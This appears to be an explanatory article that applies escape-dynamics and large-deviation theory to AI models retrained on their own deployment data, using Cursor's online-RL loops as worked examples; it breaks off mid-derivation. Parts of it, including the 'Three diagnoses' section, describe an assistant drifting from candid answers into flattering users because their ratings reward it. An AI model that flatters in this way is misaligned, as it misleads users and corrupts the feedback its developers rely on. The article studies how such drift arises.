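# Rare, Sudden Drift in Continually Updated AI Systems and the Theory of Escape Dynamics

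## What an escape is and where the theory came from

Escape dynamics is a theory about learners that keep adjusting to recent data when their own actions help to produce those data. Examples include a central bank that re-estimates its model of the economy and uses it to set policy, and a firm that learns its demand curve from sales at prices it chose. Economists found that such a learner can stay close to one pattern of behaviour for a very long time and then leave it quickly, even though its surroundings haven't changed and no single large shock has hit it. They call this departure an escape. Mathematicians had already developed tools for studying rare events, and the theory uses them to calculate the most likely path of an escape and how much longer the wait for one becomes as the learner gives less weight to new data.

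AI models that developers keep retraining on the models' own interactions have the same circular structure, so escape is a candidate explanation for one kind of failure, in which a model behaves well through many updates and then begins to behave badly after an unlucky run of data. However, the proofs cover only simple learners with a handful of parameters, and no published study appears to have fitted the theory to a deployed language model.

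### How a model comes to shape its own training data

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train it on a huge body of text and then "post-train" it into an assistant. In a May 2025 post about ChatGPT, OpenAI described two steps of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to prompts, reward signals from several sources score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, according to an OpenAI statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

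The developer then saves this version of the weights, called a checkpoint, and deploys it. It stays in use until the next update replaces it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, in about a year.

Data produced while a checkpoint is deployed can be used to train the next one. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes learning from logs that record the user's task, the model's reply, and the user's next message, which may contain a correction. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that redeploys the updated model after each round of training to collect data for the next round. This kind of feedback loop can also arise without anyone designing it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) points out that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on web text that included passages people had generated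 with GPT-3 and chosen to share. Users' choices about what to share then act as an implicit reward, which developers may find hard to control.

This cycle of deploying, collecting data, training and deploying again is an update loop. The new checkpoint need not start from the old one's weights. OpenAI describes post-training as starting from a pre-trained base model, in which case earlier checkpoints can influence the new one through the data alone. The theory requires only that the data depend on which checkpoint was running. For example, data from a model that never refuses a certain request contain no evidence of how users would react to a refusal, and the ratings of a model that flatters come from users it has flattered.

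### The gain, or how fast old data fade

How far one odd batch of data can move a learner depends on its gain, ε, which is the weight it gives to its newest data at each update. In the simplest case the learner keeps a single estimate x and moves it part of the way towards each new observation y:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \varepsilon\,(y_{n+1} - x_n)$$

If the nth observation gets a gain of 1/n, the gain shrinks over time and the estimate is the plain average of all observations so far. After 1,000 observations, each has a weight of one thousandth, so a new observation hardly moves the estimate.

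A constant-gain learner keeps ε fixed, so an observation that is k updates old has weight ε(1−ε)^k. Sargent and Söderström (2000) derive this formula in *The conquest of American inflation* for a public that forecasts inflation. At ε = 0.02, the newest observation has a weight of 2%. That weight halves in about 34 updates, and after 200 updates less than a fiftieth of it remains.

Forgetting is sensible when the world may be changing, but a learner that forgets never fully settles on an estimate. If observations vary independently around a fixed mean with standard deviation σ, the constant-gain estimate eventually varies around that mean with standard deviation σ√(ε/(2−ε)). At ε = 0.02 this is about a tenth of σ, and more data does not reduce it.

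Retraining a language model can, in theory, take exactly this form. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses an idealised model that, after each round, perfectly reproduces the distribution of its training data. Suppose nine tenths of every new training set come from the previous model and one tenth comes from a fixed source of real text. Each round then closes a tenth of the remaining distance to the real text, which is a constant gain of 0.1. The paper concludes that a fairly small amount of real data steadies training even when synthetic data are abundant. But this result concerns averages over unlimited data, so it doesn't rule out escapes, which come from chance variation in finite samples.

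### Rest points, mean dynamics and escapes

A commuter can drive to work through a tunnel or over a bridge, and each morning she picks the route she expects to be quicker. She correctly believes that the tunnel takes 30 minutes on average. Because of one bad trip years ago, she thinks the bridge takes 40, but it actually takes 25. She updates her estimate of a route only when she drives it, using a constant gain.

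A rest point is a state that the average update leaves unchanged. Her tunnel estimate has one at 30 minutes, where slow and fast mornings cancel out. For a general learner, write each update as ε·g(x, data), and let ḡ(x) be the average of g over the data that a learner in state x would generate. Rest points are the solutions of ḡ(x) = 0. A rest point is stable if average updates return nearby states to it.

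The commuter is also in a self-confirming equilibrium, a rest point at which the learner's beliefs fit the data its own actions produce but may be wrong about actions it does not take. She is right about the tunnel but wrong about the bridge, and she will never find out as long as she avoids the bridge. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, defined the idea for games. Each player responds as well as possible to beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be false about situations that never arise. Pierpaolo Battigalli had independently introduced the notion in 1987 as "conjectural equilibrium", as Formenti (2026) notes in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. Such an equilibrium can be bad and still last because, as *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique* explains, the mistaken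 belief leads to an action that yields no evidence against it.

The mean dynamics are the path a learner would follow if every update equalled its average. Suppose the commuter starts with a tunnel estimate of 36 minutes, her gain is 0.02, and every trip takes exactly 30. Her estimate falls smoothly toward 30, closing 2% of the remaining gap each day. The path solves dx/dt = ḡ(x), with time measured as t = nε, so one unit of t is 50 updates at this gain. QuantEcon's online lecture *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics* reports proofs that, under suitable conditions, a learner with noisy updates and a gain that falls like 1/n converges to a rest point of the mean dynamics with probability one. With a constant gain, the learner converges only in a weaker, statistical sense as ε shrinks. At any fixed ε, it keeps fluctuating around the rest point and occasionally wanders far away.

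An escape is a departure from a stable rest point caused by an unlikely run of data, with no change in the average update. If the commuter's gain is 0.1 and the tunnel takes 45 minutes on eleven mornings in a row, her estimate passes 40. She then tries the bridge, finds it quick and stays with it. She switches even though the general pattern of traffic has not changed and none of the eleven trips was unusual by itself.

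With a gain of 0.02, she would have needed 55 such mornings. The run of bad luck required for an escape gets longer in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the gain, and the probability of a run falls exponentially with its length. This is the intuition behind the theory's central formula, in which the typical wait grows like exp(S/ε) as ε shrinks. Here S, the escape cost, measures how improbable the most likely escape is. Eleven equally slow mornings may not be her most likely escape. A longer stretch of mildly slow ones might be more probable, and finding the most probable combination is the main computational task.

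### From American inflation to a general theory

The idea comes from macroeconomics. Christopher Sims in 1988 and Heetaik Chung in 1990 simulated governments that keep re-estimating the trade-off between inflation and unemployment and set inflation accordingly. Thomas Sargent's 1999 book *The Conquest of American Inflation* did the same with a government that learns at a constant gain. Sargent and Söderström describe one run of 1,000 periods in which inflation starts near its self-confirming value of 5%, drops almost to zero, stays there for a long time and creeps back up before dropping again. The sudden drops resembled the end of high American inflation in the early 1980s under Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve. The model is a shaky account of that history, since Sargent and Söderström report that both versions they estimated fit the actual inflation data badly, but interest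 in the simulated drops has lasted.

Even in the early models, what happened after an escape depended on the details of the learning rule. According to QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation*, when the simulated governments of Sims and Chung escaped, they stayed near low inflation, apparently for good. Sargent's constant-gain government repeatedly escaped and relapsed.

Simulations had shown that escapes keep taking the same direction, and *Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) explained why. The paper models an escape as the mean dynamics plus an extra push, measures how improbable the shocks behind each push would be, and solves for the most probable path out. Nearly all escapes follow this path, called the escape route, when the gain is small. When Cho and colleagues simulated 1,000 escapes at a gain of 0.001, all of them stayed close to the computed route. Their method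 comes from the theory of large deviations, the branch of probability that deals with very rare events. Freidlin and Wentzell had developed it for systems that random noise disturbs continuously, and Dupuis and Kushner had extended it to step-by-step learning algorithms.

Earlier work had mostly studied learners that move from one equilibrium to another, as the commuter does. Once she is on the bridge, her exaggerated idea of the tunnel keeps her there. The inflation model, however, has only one equilibrium, so beliefs that leave it have nowhere else to settle, and in time they return.

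Williams (2019), in *Escape Dynamics in Learning Models*, extended the calculation to a wider class of learning models and corrected an error. Williams's 2001 dissertation, on which the 2002 paper drew, had simplified the cost using a theorem that does not apply in this setting. Williams explains that the error matters only for models in which the economy has its own dynamics, and that in practice the two calculations gave similar results. The error does not affect the simpler, static version of the inflation model, because Cho and colleagues had computed the cost directly for that version.

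Williams also showed that a constant gain is not enough to produce large, regular escapes. In one example, a monopolist learns its demand curve from its own sales. When shocks that raise its costs tend to coincide with shocks that lower demand, the firm comes to believe that customers are twice as sensitive to price as they are, and it charges about 3.3. Occasionally its estimate jumps close to the truth and the price rises towards 5, then slowly falls back. When the shocks are independent, the firm's beliefs at equilibrium are correct, and simulations lasting up to millions of periods produced no escape of comparable size. Economists have since applied the theory to currency crises and oil prices. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* follows a 2025 paper by Sargent and Williams that applies related tools to the inflation of the 2020s.

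### Good escapes, and drift that is not an escape

Under the definition, an escape can be helpful or harmful. In the inflation model, the escape improved matters because the rest point had high inflation with no lasting fall in unemployment. The monopolist escapes towards the price that actually maximises its expected profit, which is good for the firm and bad for its customers. Buyers also lose in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024), which models two firms that use self-updating pricing algorithms. The market goes through recurrent episodes of collusive prices even though the model rules out every channel for collusion.

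For an AI model, the effect of an escape depends on whether the rest point is the behaviour its developers intended. An escape is a loss if the loop has settled on honest answers, but if it has settled on flattery, an escape might produce the first data on how users respond to candour. Relying on such an escape would be a poor plan, though. Sargent and Söderström warned that the dynamics that lower inflation in their simulations are bound to bring it back, and they hoped that their account of American policy was wrong.

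Ordinary steady drift is a different process, in which the average update itself gradually moves the estimate. Suppose roadworks raise the tunnel's average time to 42 minutes, and every trip takes exactly that long. With a gain of 0.02, the commuter's estimate passes 40 minutes on the 89th trip, and she switches to the bridge without any bad luck. In both cases, a diary of only her routes would show months of tunnel and then the bridge, so one would need the trip times to tell them apart. Real cases can mix the two. Cho and colleagues found that once chance has carried the government's beliefs a little way along the escape route, the average updates push them further in the same direction.

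Halving the gain roughly doubles the time that steady drift takes, from 89 trips to 179 in the commuter's case. For an escape, halving the gain squares the factor exp(S/ε), so a factor of 100 becomes 10,000.

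## Describing a deployed update loop as a constant-gain learner

To use the theory on a deployed model, one first has to write its update loop in the same form as the commuter's estimate:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \varepsilon\, g(x_n, D_n)$$

Here x_n is the learner's state when checkpoint n is deployed, D_n is the data that arrive while that checkpoint runs, g is the direction and relative size of the change training makes, and ε is the gain. Feedback enters through D_n, because users would have behaved differently with a different checkpoint.

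Any sequence of checkpoints fits this equation if g is unrestricted. The equation becomes informative when g stays the same from one update to the next, ε is small and constant, and the probability of seeing any particular data depends only on the current state. Real loops violate these conditions whenever engineers change the reward or users change their habits.

The state x is the hardest part to choose. Strictly, it should include the weights, the running averages of past adjustments that training software often keeps, and any old logs retained in the training set, because all of these carry past information into later updates. Nobody can compute escape routes for a state with a trillion components, so a practical analysis would track a few summary numbers, such as the share of requests the model refuses. No theorem justifies this approximation for language models, and two checkpoints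 with the same refusal rate may respond differently to the same data.

### Two loops at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has published accounts of two such loops. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes the loop behind Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Training uses a policy gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model acts partly at random so that training can compare the rewards of different actions.

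The post illustrates the reward with a simplified rule in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward therefore shows a suggestion when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

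In the equation, x is Tab's weights and D_n is the record of what Tab showed and what users did with it. The record has a gap, because when Tab shows nothing, the reward is 0 whether users would have accepted the suggestion 5% or 95% of the time. A withheld suggestion therefore yields no evidence about itself. To see what this does to learning, suppose the model shows one kind of suggestion with probability q, and a single adjustable score z sets q through the logistic function q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the simplest policy gradient, the average update to z is

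$$\bar g(z) = q\,(1-q)\,(p - 0.25)$$

The factor q is there because only shown suggestions contribute. If users would accept the suggestion 60% of the time, the average update makes the model more likely to show it. But when the model shows it on one occasion in a thousand, the update is about 250 times weaker than when it shows it half the time, and at q = 0 there is no update. The formula leaves out the fact that a real network shares weights between situations, so success with similar suggestions might bring this one back.

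Cursor's other loop trains Composer, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs a set of tests on the new version and deploys it if there is no significant regression. Because the cycle is short, the data are fully or almost fully "on-policy", meaning that they come from the same model that is being trained. In an A/B test, which compares versions on live users, the improved model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

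The release tests are part of g, since a rejected candidate leaves x unchanged. They block updates that damage what they measure and let other changes through. They could also miss a slow decline if they compare each candidate only with its predecessor. Ten releases that each lose half a point, too little to count as significant, would lose five points in total.

### What sets the gain

Developers don't choose ε directly. It results from several settings, and the simplest are the learning rate and the number of training steps per update. Suppose that the newest data are best fitted by a value y, and that the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, has curvature h around it. One gradient step with learning rate η moves x a fraction ηh of the way to y, and k steps on the same data move it a fraction

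$$\varepsilon = 1 - (1 - \eta h)^k$$

With ηh = 0.001, the gain is 0.001 for an update of one step, about 0.095 for a hundred steps, and about 0.63 for a thousand. A network's loss curves differently in different directions, so the gain of a single update also varies by direction, and using one ε is a simplification.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) calls the two ends of this range "greedy deploy", where the developer releases the model after every step, and "lazy deploy", where the model trains on many samples between releases. In the paper's experiments, greedy deploy generally did better when the model had little influence on its data, and lazy deploy when the influence was strong.

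Details of the training algorithm can make the gain vary from batch to batch. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such detail, though for training in simulated coding sessions and not the live loop. The model attempts each task several times, and training compares the rewards within the group. A common recipe then divides the differences by their standard deviation. Cursor dropped this step because it hugely amplifies trivial differences in behaviour when all attempts are equally correct. The step therefore makes the gain largest when the data are least informative.

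If a developer trains each version on the last W batches, equally weighted, the average age of the data and the variance of a simple average match those of a constant-gain learner with ε = 2/(W + 1). A window of 99 batches thus corresponds to a gain of 0.02. The developer has no fixed gain in the strict sense, since each batch counts fully until it drops out of the window, and the match holds only once the window has filled with data from the loop itself. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, simulated small regression models that retrain on a sliding window of 600 items, some of which are the models' own predictions. The system's behaviour changed noticeably around step 600, when the share of recycled predictions stopped rising.

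If the developer never discards any data, the gain shrinks as the data accumulate. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* compares the two cases in its idealised language model, again with one-tenth real text in each new batch. When each batch replaces the last, the model halves its distance from the real text in about seven rounds. When it keeps every batch, the distance falls like t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. A learner that keeps all its data is therefore hard to move from its current state, even when it needs to correct a mistake.

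Developers also use replay, which mixes older examples into each new batch, and penalties for changing the model too much. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, survey both as remedies for "catastrophic forgetting", the sharp loss of old abilities when a model learns something new. Both can lower the gain, but they can also move the rest point, and which of these happens depends on what the penalty refers to. Suppose training minimises

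$$\tfrac{h}{2}(x-y)^2 + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}(x-x_{\text{ref}})^2$$

where κ is the strength of the penalty. If the reference is the previous checkpoint, the solution is x_n + [h/(h + κ)](y − x_n). The penalty then cuts the gain, to 0.1 when κ = 9h, and leaves the rest point alone. If the reference is a fixed base model, the solution always lies between y and the base, and the rest point shifts towards the base. Replay from a fixed archive behaves like the second kind of penalty, because the archive keeps pulling in the same direction however the model changes.

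Composer 2's training included a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Anyone modelling a loop like this would need to know which reference distribution the penalty uses and how often the developer resets it. Resetting the reference to the latest checkpoint every month allows drift that a fixed reference would resist.

Batch size does not appear in ε, but it strongly affects the noise. If an update averages m independent interactions, the escape cost S is m times its value for a single interaction. Tab could see over 30 million requests in a two-hour cycle, which would make an escape too improbable to worry about if the requests were independent. They aren't, because a faulty logging script or a newly popular programming library affects many users at once. So if a loop of this size does escape, the cause is probably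 noise shared by many interactions. In that case m should count independent disturbances, and there could be few of them. This conclusion is inferred from the formula rather than measured.

### Continuing from the last checkpoint or starting again

A loop can carry its history forward in the weights or only in the data. Composer's live loop adjusts the deployed weights every few hours, so each checkpoint inherits what its predecessors learned. Between major versions, Cursor restarts training from an earlier point. Composer 2 began from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that version 2.5 began from the same checkpoint. A habit in Composer 2's weights could therefore reach version 2.5 only through training data, rewards or tests that carried traces of it.

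For a loop that always restarts from a fixed base, the state x is therefore the retained data, and the gain depends on how much data the developer keeps. A window of 99 batches still gives a gain of about 0.02. If each version trains only on data from its predecessor, the gain is close to 1, and the formula exp(S/ε) no longer applies because it describes what happens as ε shrinks. Escapes can still be rare in such a loop if its batches are large, but the small quantity in the calculation is then 1/m, where m is again the number of independent interactions in a batch.

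### Rest points and the stability test

Once the parts are in place, setting the average update ḡ(x) to zero gives the rest points. To test whether a rest point x* is stable, look at a small displacement u = x − x*. To a first approximation, the average update changes it to

$$u_{n+1} = (I + \varepsilon J)\,u_n$$

where I is the identity matrix and J is the matrix of partial derivatives of ḡ at x*. An eigenvector of J is a direction that J only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. Each update multiplies a displacement in that direction by 1 + ελ. The rest point is stable if |1 + ελ| is below 1 for every eigenvalue. When the gain is small, this amounts to every eigenvalue having a negative real part. When it is large, the learner can overshoot. With λ = −3 and ε = 0.8, the factor is −1.4, and the state swings ever more widely from side to side.

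J includes the effect of the model on its own data, which is easiest to see with one number. Suppose the learner tracks the average of its data, and that average is a + bx, where b measures how strongly the model's behaviour feeds back into what it sees. Then

$$\bar g(x) = a - (1-b)\,x$$

The rest point is a/(1 − b) and the eigenvalue is −(1 − b). With no feedback, b = 0 and the learner settles at a. With b = 0.5, it settles at twice that value and returns from a disturbance half as fast. When b is above 1, the rest point is unstable because any deviation produces data that move the learner further away.

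A value of b just below 1 passes the test, but the learner then wanders much further from the same rest point than it would at a lower b. For small gains, the variance of its fluctuations is about εσ²/[2(1 − b)], where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the data. At b = 0.95, this variance is twenty times as large as at b = 0.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* studies the same feedback in models that predict an outcome such as how long people will watch a video. A penalty of strength δ on the size of the predictions changes the stability condition from |b| < 1 to |b| < 1 + δ. With b = 1.5, ordinary retraining diverges, but a penalty of 1 reduces the factor per round to 0.75. The predictions then settle at the wrong scale but rank the alternatives correctly.

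The same paper shows how to estimate b from only three successive models. If the predictions move by 0.30 in one round and by 0.24 in the same direction in the next, the ratio is 0.8, which equals b when there is no penalty. The result assumes unlimited data and an unchanging environment. In a deployed loop close to its rest point, most of the movement between checkpoints would be noise, so a developer would probably have to displace the model deliberately and watch how it returns.

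### What "performatively stable" means

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a machine-learning theory of models that change the data they learn from. It calls a model performatively stable if the model has the lowest possible loss on the data that result from deploying it, so retraining on those data returns the same model. For gradient training on a convex loss (one shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips), the performatively stable points are the rest points of the mean dynamics, apart from complications at the edges of the allowed parameter range. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so its average update can also be zero at points that aren't performatively stable.

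A performatively stable model may not be the best one to deploy. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a coin flip whose odds depend partly on the prediction. Suppose that, for one type of coin, the chance of heads is 0.7 plus a quarter of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 0.5. Retraining settles on a prediction of about 0.77, which is also the true chance once the model is deployed. But predicting 0.9 gives the lowest average squared error, because it raises the true chance to 0.8 and so makes the flip more predictable. Retraining would move the prediction back down from 0.9, since only about 80% of flips would come up heads.

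In this literature, a point is "stable" if retraining leaves it unchanged, but retraining from elsewhere may not lead there. In another example, the model's parameter lies between −1 and 1, and the only performatively stable value is 0. Full retraining from any other value makes the parameter jump between −1 and 1 forever. A short calculation shows that small gradient steps lead smoothly to 0 in the same example, so whether the learner converges to 0 depends on the gain.

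Their main theorem gives a sufficient condition for retraining to converge. Let s measure how much the data distribution changes when the model changes, L how sharply the loss gradient responds to changes in the data, and c the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round of full retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most sL/c. If sL/c is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable point. This condition corresponds to b < 1 in the one-number example.

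This theorem assumes unlimited data. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner gets close to the stable point and stays close in every later round. Their proof assumes that the number of samples per round grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds so far. This growth makes large sampling errors in later rounds so unlikely that their total probability stays small. A loop with fixed-size batches lacks this protection, and escapes can occur in it.

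Two 2026 papers loosen the theory's other assumptions. One, *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026), lets a fraction α of the data come from outside sources that the model doesn't affect. The factor per round becomes (1 − α)sL/c, so a loop with a factor of 1.25 becomes stable if 40% of its data come from outside. If the outside world changes, the stable point moves and the model follows it in a steady drift. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining is at most a constant plus a multiple of the total distance the stable point travels.

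Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study loops where no single stable model exists. This can happen when people act on a threshold, as when a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. They prove that, however the population reacts, a random choice among all the models a learner has produced is approximately stable if the learner has "no regret", meaning that its long-run average loss is no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The guarantee applies to this random mixture and does not constrain the latest checkpoint. A learner that spent 1% of its history far from its usual behaviour could still satisfy the theorem.

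### A stable point that is worse

*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that a loop can pass the stability test at an undesirable point even when the model fits its own data as well as possible. The mechanism is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. When two overlapping features occur together, each distorts the network's reading of the other, so the overlap does little harm if they rarely occur together.

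In the simplest task, a learner must represent three features in two dimensions, and it chooses between a safe branch and a better one. The safe branch never requires features 1 and 2 together, so a learner that always takes it stores them in the same direction. If it then tries the better branch, which often requires both, it earns −0.5, compared with 0 on the safe branch, and so it estimates that the better branch is worse. It would have earned 0.5 if it had refitted its representation to that branch.

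Always taking the safe branch and always taking the better one are both stable, with an unstable point between them. With these rewards, the paper's formula puts that point at taking the better branch about 44% of the time. A learner that starts below this rate ends up always taking the safe branch, even though its return improves throughout.

Unlike the commuter's mistake about the bridge, this one can persist despite regular evidence. Shi and colleagues show that the trap remains even when the learner must sometimes take the better branch, as long as those visits carry too little weight in training to change the shared representation. They also prove that if replay keeps the weight of the best action's data above a threshold, the learner comes to prefer that action, provided it started with some chance of choosing it.

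The proofs use idealised updates without random noise, so they describe where the average update leads but give no rate of escape. The paper also reports experiments with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on small neural networks. With a two-dimensional representation, only 4 of the 100 runs that started with a preference for the safe branch ended up favouring the better one, compared with all 100 that started with the opposite preference. With 64 dimensions, every run ended up favouring the better branch. The experiment doesn't show that the 4 exceptions had first settled in the trap, so they shouldn't be counted as escapes.

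The remedy had mixed results on standard benchmarks. Rebalancing replay across the phases of a task raised the returns of the TD-MPC2 algorithm on both simulated robots tested, but it lowered the return of another algorithm, SAC, on one of them from 39.9 to 28.8. According to the paper, the gains on public tasks do not show that superposition caused the original weakness.

### Three diagnoses

Suppose developers want an assistant to give candid answers, and after two hundred updates they find that it flatters. The cause is steady drift if candour was never a rest point, because the average update then carried the model away from it. If candour was a rest point, or the model had long been flattering, there are three other possibilities, which require different responses.

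Candour may be an unstable rest point, in which case a slight lean towards flattery attracts ratings that reward more flattery, and the lean grows at every update. Larger batches help little because they only make the initial lean smaller. If the growth rate is λ, halving the initial lean delays the drift by about 0.7/(ελ) updates. The developers have to change the feedback, for instance by altering the reward or adding a penalty measured against a fixed model.

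Flattery may be a stable rest point that the loop reached long ago. In that case, the model's own data keep reinforcing it, and small departures towards candour die out. Lowering the gain makes the problem worse because the model keeps flattering users for longer. The loop lacks data on how users respond to candid answers, and the work on superposition traps suggests that a few such examples may not be enough.

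Candour may instead be stable, and the model may have escaped from it. Lower gain and larger batches are then very effective, because the typical time before an escape grows exponentially with both 1/ε and the number of independent interactions per batch.

In principle, developers could tell these cases apart by returning to a checkpoint shortly before the change and repeating the update from that checkpoint many times, with fresh data each time. The average of these updates would point away from candour if candour is unstable, and back towards it if the model escaped, as long as the checkpoint had not yet passed the point of no return. For a live product, this would mean deploying copies of an old checkpoint to separate groups of users, because developers can't tell from stored logs how users would have responded to a different run of events.

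Candour and flattery can also both be stable, like the two branches in the superposition task. Random variation in the updates then only has to move the model across the boundary between them, after which the average update moves it the rest of the way.

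## Computing the most likely escape route and its cost

The eigenvalues in the previous section measure how quickly a learner recovers from a small disturbance, but not how likely a large one is, so a learner can recover quickly and still escape often. *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory* (Yan, 2026) simulates an ecosystem with a consumer species, its food supply and two stable states. After a small disturbance, the system recovers about twice as fast near one state as near the other, yet under random shocks it is near the faster-recovering state only about 36% of the time. *Large Deviations Analysis For Regret Minimizing Stochastic Approximation Algorithms* (Qian and Krishnamurthy, 2024) argues that once a learning algorithm is close to its rest point, its chance of leaving the neighbourhood may be a better measure of stability than the spread of its ordinary fluctuations.

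To estimate that chance, we follow the learner from the rest point to the edge of the region and add up how much bad luck each stretch requires. Suppose a learner tracks how often users accept one type of code suggestion, and each user independently accepts it with probability 0.4. After each showing, the learner records y = 1 for an acceptance or y = 0 for a rejection and, like the commuter, moves its estimate x a fraction ε of the way towards y. It stops showing the suggestion once the estimate falls below 0.25, so it receives no more data and the estimate never changes again. The threshold comes from Cursor's simplified reward rule, but the example is not a model of Cursor's product.

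The mean dynamics are dx/dt = 0.4 − x, with a stable rest point at 0.4. The learner's estimate is right on average, and the suggestion is worth showing. We want to know how long random fluctuations take to push the estimate down to 0.25.

### Pricing an unlikely run of data

The method starts by adding a perturbation v to the mean dynamics:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \bar g(x) + v$$

The perturbation v represents luck. If users accept a share q of the suggestions during some period, instead of the usual 0.4, then v = q − 0.4. When the estimate is 0.325, the average update raises it at a rate of 0.075, so v must be −0.075 just to hold the estimate there, and more negative to push it lower.

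Each perturbation then needs a price that reflects how improbable it is. The price comes from the log moment-generating function of the updates,

$$H(x,a) = \log \mathbb{E}\,\exp\big(a \cdot g(x,D)\big)$$

where the average runs over the data that a learner in state x would see. The variable a is an auxiliary one, with as many components as x. The slope of H at a = 0 is the average update and its curvature there is the variance, while its values further out describe the extremes. The Legendre transform of H turns this information into a price:

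$$L(x,v) = \sup_a \big[\,a\cdot(\bar g(x)+v) - H(x,a)\,\big]$$

If a learner made k independent updates while staying at state x, the probability that the updates averaged ḡ(x) + v would be roughly exp(−k·L(x, v)). L(x, v) is zero when v = 0, because ḡ(x) is the mean update.

For the suggestion learner, H(x, a) = log(0.6 + 0.4eᵃ) − ax, and the price works out as

$$L = q\,\log\frac{q}{0.4} + (1-q)\,\log\frac{1-q}{0.6}$$

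This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability q and the true coin. At q = 0.25 it is about 0.050, so the probability of a run with 25% acceptances shrinks by about 5% with each extra update. *A Weak Convergence Approach to Large Deviations for Stochastic Approximations* (Hult, Lindhe and colleagues, 2025) derives the equivalent formula for stochastic gradient descent, which trains on randomly drawn examples. There, L for a given movement is the smallest divergence from the real training data that would make that movement the average one.

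If the noise in the updates is Gaussian with variance σ², the cost simplifies to v²/(2σ²), so doubling v quadruples the cost.

One unit of time contains 1/ε updates, so a short stretch dt contains dt/ε of them and has probability exp(−L·dt/ε). Multiplying the probabilities of successive stretches adds their exponents:

$$P(\text{path}) \approx \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^T L(x,v)\,dt\Big)$$

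The escape cost S is the smallest value of this integral over all perturbations v and durations T that carry the learner from its rest point to the edge of the region. When the gain is small, almost all escapes stay close to the lowest-cost path. If one route has a cost of 0.10 and another 0.13, the first is about 20 times as likely at ε = 0.01 and about ten trillion times as likely at ε = 0.001.

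The most obvious way for the suggestion learner to fail is an unbroken run of rejections. At a gain of 0.02, this takes 24 updates and has a cost of 0.240. If users instead accept a steady 20% of suggestions, the estimate takes about 69 updates to reach the threshold, but the cost falls to 0.127, which makes this route hundreds of times as likely. The lowest-cost path, along which the acceptance rate changes, has an even lower cost.

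S is proportional to the batch size m for the same reason, because producing the same average takes m times as many unlucky outcomes. A learner with a gain of 0.1 and ten suggestions per update has the same S/ε as one with a gain of 0.01 and a single suggestion.

### Solving for the cheapest path

Minimising a total price over all paths is a standard problem in control theory and classical mechanics. The cheapest path satisfies a pair of differential equations known as Hamilton's equations:

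$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial a}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial x}$$

Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Numerical computation of rare events via large deviation theory*, explain a useful shortcut. H stays constant along the cheapest path, and on a path that starts at a rest point it is zero throughout. The cost then reduces to

$$S = \int a \cdot dx$$

With only one dimension, the condition H(x, a) = 0 determines a at every x, so no differential equation remains to solve.

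In the Gaussian approximation, the suggestion learner's noise has variance 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the condition becomes a(0.4 − x) + 0.12a² = 0. One solution is a = 0, which gives the mean dynamics and costs nothing. The other is a = −(0.4 − x)/0.12. Integrating it from 0.4 down to 0.25 gives

$$S = \frac{0.15^2}{0.24} \approx 0.094$$

The exact calculation replaces the Gaussian with the real accept-or-reject data. The condition is now

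$$\log(0.6 + 0.4e^a) = a\,x$$

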